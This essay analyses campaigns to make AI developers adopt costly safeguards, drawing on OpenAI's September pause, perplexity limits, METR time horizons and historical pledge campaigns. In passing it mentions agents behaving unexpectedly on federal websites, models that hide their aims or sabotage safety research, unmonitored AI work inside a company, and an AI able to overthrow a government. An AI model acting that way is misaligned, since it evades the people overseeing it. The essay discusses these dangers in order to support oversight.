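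Public pressure may have influenced OpenAI's announcement of its September pause more than the decision to pause. OpenAI announced the pause on September 25, five days after it began and within hours of disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites.

The incidents probably explain most of OpenAI's decision to stop, and the written threshold probably explains how it treated Astra. Regulation is the least convincing explanation for the dates, though it could explain why OpenAI wanted common rules afterwards. Anthropic later delayed training even though it had already dropped its binding promise to do so, which suggests that a company can hold back without one.

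### Eleven days, or several months

The September pause shows that a leading developer can stop its most valuable work without waiting for competitors, and then restart it. This is useful evidence because companies had often spoken as if none of them could stop unless its competitors did too. But the harm to the developer may not increase steadily as a pause gets longer. Suppose a developer is two months ahead of its closest competitor, which keeps working at the same speed. An eleven-day pause would leave the developer about seven weeks ahead, but a three-month pause would put it a month behind and give its customers a reason to leave.

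The problem in September also seems to have been fairly quick to fix. OpenAI added controls at two layers of its defences and resumed within a fortnight. If its staff discovered that a model was hiding its aims, they might have no fix available, and OpenAI might have to wait for a research breakthrough before it was "confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI has not yet had to stick to that condition for months while a competitor gained ground.

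As developers rely more on their own models, they lose more work in a long pause. Fortune reports that in mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. By that crude count, a pause that took away all the agents would remove about three quarters of its labour. A pause limited to the newest models would remove less, because researchers could fall back on older ones.

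Investors could become another obstacle. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as racing towards very large share offerings. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, which avoids the problem for now.

Anthropic is delaying training for longer. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Both measures are milder than stopping all frontier training.

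### A common limit on capability

A developer could stop for longer without falling behind if its competitors stopped too. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

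They suggested perplexity as a yardstick, following Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training, and lower scores are better. A model that always gives the correct next word fragment a one-in-two chance has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4.

OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports two of the results as "loss", the logarithm of perplexity. Loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematical problems. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. This small numerical change corresponds to a very large change in ability, so developers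 would have to measure loss precisely and set any limit carefully.

A limit based on perplexity has an advantage over a cap on computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computers. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who made this point but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure. Pachocki's post also had a drawback, since it showed competitors how far OpenAI had got.

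Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own results and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, for example, had almost the same loss, at about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability. The gap in scores came from later training. Kaplan warned that if developers agreed to limit only pre-training, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

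Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best models overall (margin of error 35% to 75%). If the leading developers' models follow the same pattern, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress. It would probably slow progress less than that, because developers would move money and staff to whatever the limit didn't cover.

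The two companies also can't compare their scores, because each tests its models on its own code. An outside body could solve that by testing everyone's models on a secret set of text, though this would not address reinforcement learning. Kaplan's post raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Altman and Brockman did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that exceeded a limit, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

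Supporting a shared limit commits a company to little for now, because nobody has said where the first limit should be. Publishing the scores is a more substantial step. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep doing so, critics could at least check whether they keep any later promise to stop at a particular score.

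## How long campaign cycles take, and how fast AI changes

AI developers have set no date for agreeing on a shared limit, and their models will keep improving in the meantime. In most earlier cases, campaigners needed years to get from a cheap commitment to a costly constraint. If AI changes much faster than campaigns progress, a campaign that starts with a cheap demand may reach the costly one too late.

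### How long the earlier cases took

| Case | First ask to pledge or law | Pledge or law to fulfilment | First cheap win to a costly constraint in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cage-free eggs, United States | About 10 years (2005–2015) | 6.6 years on average for leading restaurants and convenience stores | Roughly 11 to 17 years (small pledges in 2005–2011, typical full switch about 2022) |
| Meat chickens, three British restaurant chains | 3 to 5 years (2016 to 2019–2021) | Abandoned after about 5 to 7 years | Not reached |
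| Meat chickens, Norway | 6 years | Just under 2 years, if on time | The costly change came first |
| Palm oil | 2 months for Nestlé (2010) | Up to 5 years for the refiners (2013–2018) | 6 years for Nestlé, up to 14 for the refiners (from 2004) |
| Equator Principles | 1 year (2002–2003) | Not established | Not established |
| British slave trade | 20 years (1787–1807) | 4 years, until heavy penalties | 18 years (1788–1806) |
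| British colonial slavery | 10 years (1823–1833) | 5 years | 15 years (1823–1838) |
| Toxic releases | Not known | 3 years (1986–1989) | At least 4 years (1986 to the order for limits in 1990) |
| Trans fat | 10 years for the label (1993–2003) | 3 years | 15 years (2003–2018) |
| AI safety frameworks | Not known | 9 months allowed after Seoul, though not every company complied | 20 months at Anthropic (2023–2025) |

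These durations make campaigns look quicker than they are, because campaigns that never succeed have no end date and so aren't counted. The 6.6-year average that Faunalytics cites is also too low, because it leaves out companies still working on their egg pledges, and it will rise as they finish.

In five of the cases (eggs, Norwegian chickens, the slave trade, slavery and trans fat), getting agreement took longer than carrying it out. Some of that time went on detours, such as the deal the Humane Society of the United States made with the egg industry in 2011 to seek a national law requiring larger cages. Campaigns for state bans stopped, but Congress refused to pass the law, and the deal collapsed in 2014. Pledges then came quickly, and the main wave was over by the end of 2016, according to Open Philanthropy's timeline. But advocates had already spent years holding annual sessions with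 food companies' buyers, and the speed of the pledges may have depended on that earlier work.

Nobody seems to have published an average length for campaigns against single companies. The known examples range from two months for Nestlé to more than two years for Ahold Delhaize, which only had to agree to a new deadline. Companies can meet very small demands even faster. The Humane League found 31 North American companies that had promised to be cage-free by 2020 but had not disclosed their progress, according to Animal Charity Evaluators' *Program Outputs* (2021). Most reported their progress after private talks. The group named the others in a public report in January 2021, and four of them responded within a couple of days. In the end, 25 of the 31 reported progress or set a new timetable.

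### How METR measures the speed of AI

The most widely quoted measure of how fast AI is improving is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models managed tasks of about an hour in March 2025 and now manage tasks of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set.

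METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model completes 60% of four-hour tasks and 30% of ten-hour tasks, its horizon is between four and ten hours. The model usually works several times faster than a person.

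Converting campaign lengths into doublings gives a rough comparison of speeds.

| Period | Length | Doublings at 3.6 months each | Doublings at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenpeace's campaign against Nestlé | 2 months | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Anthropic's implied promise to pause | 29 months | 8 | 4 |
| Average cage-free switch | 79 months | 22 | 11 |
| A ten-year deadline | 120 months | 33 | 17 |

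The last column uses the average pace since 2019 estimated in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure. Progress sped up during that period. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. At those rates, horizons doubled about six times while Anthropic's promise lasted.

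The calculation shows only that a company signing a ten-year pledge about AI would be making a promise about a technology that nobody can describe yet, whereas an egg buyer in 2015 knew what a hen would be like in 2025. None of this works as a forecast, since thirty-three doublings from 27 hours would give a task that takes one person more than 20 million years, which is a meaningless figure.

### What the time horizon leaves out

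The estimated doubling time is more reliable than the estimated horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10% change in the doubling time would mean 30 to 37 doublings in ten years instead of 33. METR may also have hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time too, but this remains untested.

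Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. So eight doublings in one period may represent more progress than eight in another.

A bigger worry is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. They are self-contained, and most have answers that a computer can check. METR's update added some tasks that need judgment, and models did badly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

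Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's data with figures on the work that AI does inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolation for September was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The comparison includes little or no data from Anthropic, and the extrapolation is not METR's own measurement, but these limitations can't easily explain such a large gap.

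For a campaign about AI taking over a company's research, Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt the fastest timetables. They matter less for a campaign about hacking, because models have improved fastest at tasks that, like a break-in, either work or don't.

### How much time people think is left

Estimates made in November 2026 differ by more than a decade. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of an AI that could overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast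 With Paul Christiano*.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance that an AI will outdo every human expert before 2029 at around 20%, in a discussion that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. His median date for full automation was 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, put the chance before 2029 above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself for long without more computers. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, moved towards shorter timelines after METR studied how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research, but still thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress later.

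Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In early 2025, ryan_greenblatt saw reasonable arguments for an eight-hour time horizon by that August, when the new GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought this guess was much too conservative.

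Campaigners don't need to know whose forecast is right to see that a distant deadline makes a safeguard less valuable. If a safeguard due in 2030 is worthless once AI has outperformed every expert, its expected value falls by about a fifth under Erdil's odds and by more than half under Kokotajlo's. Even Erdil's median date is only about thirteen years away, which is less time than the egg campaign needed to get from its first requests to a typical company's full switch.

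### Is it too slow to start small?

Some of the delay in the table came from constraints that AI developers don't have, so the delay alone isn't enough reason for campaigners to skip the easy asks. An egg farmer has to build a barn, and a chicken company needs enough breeding birds of a slower-growing type before it can change its flocks. Faunalytics found that companies allow themselves three to seven years for the BCC, depending on the size of their supply chains. OpenAI, by contrast, can stop a training job's output in 35 seconds.

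But getting agreement usually took longer than carrying it out, and fast computers don't shorten that part. Parliament took twenty years to ban the slave trade, though it could have enforced a ban much sooner. If a developer takes five years to agree to stop, it makes little difference whether stopping then takes a minute or a month.

A specific demand and a shock can shorten the time a company takes to agree. Greenpeace named one supplier and got an answer from Nestlé in two months. OpenAI restricted its own training within weeks of the July break-in. Both companies had something to build on, since Nestlé already belonged to the RSPO and OpenAI had a written threshold. Easy early steps may therefore still be worth taking if they are ready to use when something goes wrong, but a plan that waits several years between demands is a poor fit for AI.

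Gathering evidence also causes some of the delay, as Anthropic found when newer models overtook the long laboratory trial. At the current pace, time horizons more than triple during a six-month study. A study of how hens behave outside cages stays useful for decades, but a developer can always say that a study of last year's model doesn't apply to this year's, and critics can say the same when the results are reassuring.

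A developer can quickly meet a demand to stop a training run, but some safeguards take much longer to put in place. Anthropic took 20 months to go from writing its ASL-3 safeguards to applying them, and defences against the most capable state hackers may need a government's help.

### Deadlines that depend on what a model can do

A campaign could tie its demand to a capability instead of a date, as the if-then commitments in safety frameworks do. Suppose a developer promises outside testing before it uses any model with a time horizon of 216 hours, three doublings above today's 27 hours. The promise would take effect in about 11 months if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or in 21 months at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. A fixed deadline of 18 months would come seven months too late in the first case and three months early in the second.

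The trigger is hard to measure. Cotra notes that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans more than three and a half doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the current rate. METR's new tasks should narrow the range, but models may become too capable for those as well. METR also needs at least a week or two to evaluate a model, skips some releases, and publishes horizons only for public models, so a company's internal model could reach the trigger unnoticed.

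Anthropic may be close to its threshold for AI research, which applies when automation doubles the pace of progress. According to Patel, METR spent three months inside the company and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Anthropic can fairly reply that well-scoped tasks are only part of its research. Outsiders can't easily judge that reply because, as Naam complains, Anthropic had METR remove the most compelling evidence from the public version.

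Campaigners can allow for some of this by specifying in the ask which side unclear test results favor. If the developer has to show that its model is below the threshold, unclear results trigger the safeguard, which is roughly how OpenAI treated Astra. Campaigners can also add a fixed date, so that the developer promises outside testing before any model reaches the threshold or by December 2027, whichever comes first, and would gain nothing by disputing the measurements after that date.

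## Possible sequences of demands on AI developers

Campaigners who specify both a capability and a date in a demand still have to decide what to demand first and from which company. Since 2023, groups working on AI have tried targeting a small company, a large company and the whole industry, and have also tried going to court.

### What campaigners have asked for so far

In 2023, people who knew the cage-free egg campaigns began to suggest that AI safety groups copy them. At the time, most people worried about AI wrote research for governments, and a few tiny groups demanded a halt to training. Almost nobody kept pressing one company for one specific change.

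Experienced campaigners saw two difficulties with making demands of AI developers. The first was that a food company can work out what cage-free eggs will cost, but an AI developer that falls behind its competitors may lose more than any campaign could threaten. The second was that the demands weren't precise enough. A demand for outside audits meant little when nobody had settled what an audit involved, who would do it or which models it would cover. Chicken campaigners once had a similar problem because they didn't know which breeds were best, so they got companies to promise to use whichever breeds a certifier approved once it finished its research. AI campaigners couldn't do the same because they had no such certifier to name.

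Tyler Johnston, who had worked at The Humane League, founded The Midas Project to try the method anyway. Its first big campaign, in June 2024, asked Cognition, the start-up that makes the coding agent Devin, to publish a safety policy like those of the leading developers. Johnston explained in The Midas Project's launch announcement and the discussion below it that bigger targets probably take more resources to beat, so the group wanted to build supporters and a reputation first. Animal groups had started by getting local restaurants to drop foie gras and worked up to McDonald's. A critic replied that Cognition mostly built on other companies' models, so the greatest risks lay elsewhere.

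Cognition responded with an acceptable use policy, which tells customers what they may not do with a product, but did not promise to test for dangerous capabilities. In a funding appeal for The Midas Project, Johnston admitted to a weak record on the group's main goals and guessed that companies ignore a campaign until it is big enough to threaten their reputation. The group had spent less than $25,000 and had one full-time employee, so this was hardly a fair trial of the method. But even a complete win over Cognition would not have changed what OpenAI and Google were doing. Escalating from small companies to large ones can strengthen a campaign group, but it doesn't get any one developer to go from a cheap commitment to a costly one.

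The group then checked promises that larger companies had already made. In February 2025 it graded the sixteen companies that had signed the Seoul pledge. None got higher than a B-, and six got an F, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

Campaigners made a more precise demand of Google. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, as Fortune (2025) pointed out two weeks later, and published a short one about a month after the release. That August, 63 British parliamentarians signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind. They asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to say which governments and outside groups had tested each model, and when. Google answered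 that it was fulfilling its commitments, according to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025).

Some safety researchers thought Google was an odd choice, since Meta and xAI disclosed less. But Google DeepMind is based in London and had a better reputation to lose.

Google later moved some way towards what the letter asked. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, the month of the model's release, described outside tests of the model's knowledge of weapons. It credited them only to "third party evaluator(s)", and Mowshowitz complained that nobody could check who they were. In December, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among Google's testers. It did not mention the campaign. SB 53 took effect in January 2026,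 so Google would have had to improve its reporting anyway.

In 2026 more groups made all their demands at once. On 29 September more than 60 organisations and experts, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*, demanded that companies immediately stop developing and selling frontier AI. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) lists their five conditions for lifting the ban, including independent certification before release, publication of failed tests, and criminal liability for executives. OpenAI's September pause, begun for its own reasons, ended two days after the call.

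ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company in San Francisco on 12 November and asked a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models. The groups argue that the companies are breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property, such as computer systems. If the judge lets the case proceed, the groups may be able to demand internal documents, which would be useful to other campaigners even if the groups lose.

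Three of the four had endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in March, along with trade unions and religious organisations. Signing together may have helped them sue together. Or the groups most willing to sue may just have been among the most willing to sign, which would be the same selection problem among campaigners.

### Five questions for a plan

The earlier cases suggest five questions about any planned sequence. Can outsiders check whether the company has complied? Does its first promise name the next step and its date? Who would lose money or standing if the company broke its promise? What happens if competitors refuse to do the same? Does each step give someone the means to enforce the next one?

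### From publication to a safety case

A campaign could build on disclosure in three steps:

1. The developer publishes a risk report on every powerful model, including those that only its staff use, and names the outside testers.
2. An outside reviewer reads the full report, without the deletions made for the public, and publishes an opinion on it.
3. The developer starts no frontier training run until the reviewer has accepted a safety case for it.

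California law already requires much of the publication step, so a campaign that stopped there would win little. A campaign could add more by pushing for the outside review, which has become easier to ask for since 2023. METR has reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by an imaginary developer, has sections on model reports and independent assessors that a campaigner could adapt. The American government has also set up voluntary testing of frontier models, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

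A reviewer would give the campaign someone inside the company who can see whether a training run has begun. Reviewers would also have income and a reputation to protect, and customers might come to rely on their opinions when choosing a model. A developer that dropped the review would then annoy people whose goodwill it needs. But if the developer picks and pays the reviewer, the reviewer has a reason to be lenient. A separate body could choose the reviewer instead, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can when it asks for a review.

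This sequence is most likely to fail just before the last step, where the cost jumps. British restaurant chains left the Better Chicken Commitment before its expensive step, even though all the conditions were in one pledge. Putting the safety case in the first agreement is therefore not enough. The reviewer's contract should also run well past the safety case's due date, so that someone can report a broken promise.

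### The same steps at an imaginary company

Fernhill is an invented AI developer. On 1 February 2027, after a two-month campaign, it signs a single page containing all three steps.

| Date | What Fernhill promised | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2027 | A risk report on the day of each release, naming the testers | Complies with its spring model |
| 1 September 2027 | The full report goes to a reviewer, who may publish an opinion | Misses the date |
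| 15 November 2027 | The same, under a new deadline | Complies three days early |
| 1 March 2028 | No frontier training run without a safety case that the reviewer accepts | Has to decide whether to wait |

Fernhill releases a new model on 20 September. Its reviewer has received only the public version of the report, because Fernhill's lawyers don't want an outsider publishing opinions about the rest. The pledge specified the full report, so nobody can argue about the wording. The campaigners complain privately and give Fernhill two weeks. On 4 October they publish a description of what the reviewer received next to the sentence Fernhill signed, and send both to Fernhill's staff and its twelve largest customers. A bank and a hospital chain ask to see the reviewer's opinion before they renew their contracts.

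Fernhill offers to comply by February. The campaigners insist on mid-November and refuse to move the March deadline for the safety case. If every missed deadline pushed back the later ones, Fernhill could postpone the harder step by delaying the easier one.

In the opinion, published on 12 November, the reviewer says that a third of the work Fernhill's models do inside the company is unmonitored. By February Fernhill has fixed only part of this, and the reviewer rejects its safety case. Fixing the rest would take six weeks.

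Suppose each week of delay costs Fernhill $10 million, so waiting six weeks would cost $60 million. The customers who asked about the review bring in $200 million. If Fernhill's managers see a 20% chance of losing those customers, starting the run has an expected cost of $40 million, which is less than the cost of waiting, so they start. If they think the reviewer's public objection would raise the chance to 40%, the expected cost is $80 million, and they wait. But if the repair took six months, waiting would cost about $260 million, more than losing all of those customers. On these numbers, a campaign can win a delay of weeks, but a delay of half a year would need a law or an agreement among competitors.

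Fernhill also had thirteen months between signing and the last step. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, models would by the end of that period complete tasks about twelve times as long as those they could complete when Fernhill signed. The campaigners would have done better to add a capability trigger to the March deadline.

### One developer first

A campaign could instead ask one willing developer to go ahead alone and to promise more as others join:

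1. The developer waits 14 days before using a new model in its own research, as Anthropic has said it will try to do.
2. When two competitors do the same, all three wait 30 days and let an outsider check.
3. When every leading developer has joined, they all stop at an agreed level of capability until they can show that their safeguards are good enough.

This addresses the usual excuse for not slowing down. Industry leaders have at least expressed interest. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly backed the idea. Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety also signed the employees' letter in July. Johnston told Fortune that so much agreement among bitter rivals was striking.

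Whether other developers follow the first can depend on a single company. Imagine five developers. The first will hold back whatever the others do, the second will do so if one other has, and the remaining three need two, three and four others. All five end up holding back. But if the second developer also needs two others to go first, only the first holds back. A campaign that already has one willing developer should therefore put most of its effort into the second.

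Even with all five developers holding back, the same arrangement can collapse if the most willing one stops. The developer that needed four others then drops out, followed by the one that needed three, and so on until none is left. Each developer should therefore promise a minimum that it will keep to even if the others leave. Anthropic's promise to match competitors' better safeguards sets no such minimum.

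Developers that made the same promise would have a strong reason to complain if one of them broke it. But they would have trouble finding out whether one had, because a 14-day wait happens inside the company. Competition authorities might also object, as they did to Brazil's soy moratorium, so AI companies might need their governments' approval for an agreement to hold back products.

### Steps fixed in advance

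In an if-then sequence, models' abilities decide when each step falls due:

1. The developer publishes the triggers, the tests for each one, and what it will do when a model reaches them.
2. At a lower trigger, outsiders test the model before release.
3. At a higher trigger, training stops until stronger safeguards are in place.

The company commits to the costly steps while they are still hypothetical, which makes them easier to agree to but also easier to dispute when a model nears the level that triggers them. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law, SB 53, by leaving out safeguards that its own framework required at that level. These safeguards were meant to stop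 a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

OpenAI replied that it needed them only for a model that could also work alone for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't do. It admitted that the framework was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped the benchmarks for completing tasks alone. California's Attorney General would not say whether there was an investigation.

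OpenAI may have intended the extra condition all along, but it explained it in the safety report released with the model, which is too late for a promise that is supposed to be fixed in advance. Someone outside the company should decide whether a model has reached a trigger, and the framework in force when training began should apply to the finished model.

Google's experience shows why the version of a framework matters. Its framework has warning levels that a model reaches before the more serious "critical capability levels". Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In September 2025 Google revised the framework to focus more on likely real-world harm, and under the new version the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the warning level, although it did better on a biology benchmark. Google kept its safeguards in place as a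 precaution, so the change did no obvious damage. Google also has a sensible rule that if it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it applies safeguards as though it had. A campaign could ask every developer to adopt this rule and have an outsider apply it.

When a company rewrites a trigger that no model has reached yet, hardly anyone outside the company loses. Supporters may feel betrayed, as some of Anthropic's did, but no supplier has invested on the strength of the commitment, as suppliers do when they rebuild barns to meet an animal welfare pledge. Paying an outside laboratory now to develop and run the tests would give at least one organisation a reason to object.

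### The costliest ask first

A campaign could also start with what it really wants and treat anything less as part payment:

1. It demands that developers stop building more powerful models, and endorses nothing weaker.
2. If a company or government offers less, it accepts only with a written date for the next step, and says publicly how much is still missing.
3. It keeps pressing the full demand in the meantime.

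ControlAI, a British campaign group, began this way in 2023. Leading developers wanted governments at that year's AI summit to endorse their responsible scaling policies, the forerunners of today's safety frameworks. ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* describes these policies as looking cautious while leaving companies free to keep building. By its own account, the group kept an endorsement out of the summit's statement, but developers adopted the frameworks anyway.

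ControlAI has achieved more with politicians. Its *2025 Impact report* states that by the end of 2025 it had briefed more than 200 parliamentarians, and that more than 110 British lawmakers had joined its coalition, which recognises superintelligence as a threat to national security. Joining is a cheap commitment. PauseAI, which wants a halt to frontier training, likewise asked Google only for dates and names. Even groups with the most demanding aims seem to need a request that people can agree to quickly.

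An extreme demand might also help more moderate groups, but two experiments found this effect only when the extreme group, which sociologists call a movement's radical flank, used radical tactics. In the experiments, which Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published in 2022, people read about an animal rights or climate movement with a moderate group and, in some versions, a radical one. Support for the moderate group rose when the radical group used tactics such as destroying property, because the moderates looked less extreme by comparison.

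Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed British people before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group that had not taken part. The survey can't prove that the protest caused this, and public support for Friends of the Earth is not enough to make an oil company change.

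AI campaigners mostly combine radical demands with mild tactics such as letters, petitions and lawsuits. If the experiments are right, a call for a moratorium won't by itself make a call for outside review look more reasonable. Harsher tactics might, but they could also turn AI companies' employees against the cause, more than 1,000 of whom have asked for help in slowing down.

A high opening demand might work better through bargaining, as in the door-in-the-face experiments, but only if the campaign is ready to present the smaller demand, with its dates, at the same meeting.

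### How the plans compare

| | Publication to safety case | One developer first | If-then steps | Costliest ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see compliance? | Reports, yes; training, only through the reviewer | Not without an inspector | Only if outsiders run the tests | A full stop is easy to define, but secret training is hard to spot |
| Is the next step named and dated? | Yes, if one pledge covers all three | Named, but competitors decide the date | Named, but the models decide the date | Only if the campaign insists on it |
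| Who loses by reversal? | Reviewers, and customers who rely on them | Competitors that matched the promise | Few people until a trigger applies | Nobody until a company concedes something |
| What if competitors refuse? | Reports and reviews can continue; long delays probably can't | The developer stays at its first step | The developer may use an escape clause | A company will probably refuse, so governments have to act |
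| Does it build the means to enforce more? | Yes, a reviewer with access | A little, as companies watch one another | Yes, if it pays for outside tests | It builds support but no inspectors |

The route through publication does best on these questions, mainly because it puts a reviewer in place before the company has to keep its harder promise. It would do better still if its last step had an if-then trigger and if competitors signed the same document. But it depends heavily on the review happening. If Fernhill's campaigners had not enforced the September deadline, nobody outside the company could have told them in March whether training had started.

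### The case for refusing to start small

People who reject sequencing can cite developers' own warnings, such as Amodei's 2025 estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". If a drug company talked this way about a pill, people would tell it to stop until it had shown that the pill was safe, rather than ask for the names of its laboratories. On this view, campaigners who ask for reports first concede that the company may carry on and dispute only what it must report.

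The timing may also favour a large demand. The break-ins of 2026 frightened people, and American voters have just elected a Congress that is more interested in regulating AI. Public anger fades, as Elizabeth Heyrick warned in 1824, so a campaign that first demands model reports may have no anger left to draw on when it demands a moratorium. Fight for the Future's *Statement* (2026) also warns about who writes the smaller steps. Evan Greer, the digital rights group's director, said that Congress should act on the danger without doing whatever industry leaders tell it to.

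This is a good argument against settling for reports, but a weaker one against making demands in steps, because fading anger is also a reason to take what is on offer. Wilberforce came to regret turning down a compromise when public support was at its height. The groups behind the September moratorium call want independent assessors to have full access before any ban is lifted. Those assessors would need training, secure offices and agreed tests, which would take time to arrange even if every government banned frontier AI tomorrow. An outside review won this year could start to provide what they need.

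### The case for asking only for small things

Others think a campaign can win only small steps. They argue that the companies believe they are competing for an enormous prize, so no boycott or bad headline will persuade them to give up months of work. The record so far mostly supports this view. Cognition published a use policy, and Google named some testers. Such wins have some value even if nothing follows, because a hospital choosing a model can read the report and contact the tester. A campaign that demands a halt and fails may also discourage its donors and antagonise the safety staff who might have helped it.

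But the same competition also makes developers easier to hurt. If a month's lead is very valuable, losing a month to resignations, a lawsuit or a big customer's doubts is very damaging, so a campaign may be able to win a substantial concession by threatening only a short delay.

Developers have also accepted much larger burdens than publishing a model report. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's training delay are examples, though neither company acted because a campaign group asked. If a campaign had already agreed with OpenAI on an outside reviewer and a written test for restarting, the September pause would have been the time to use them. Campaigners may be able to win only small demands in an ordinary month, but they can draft a larger one in advance and present it the week after the next incident.
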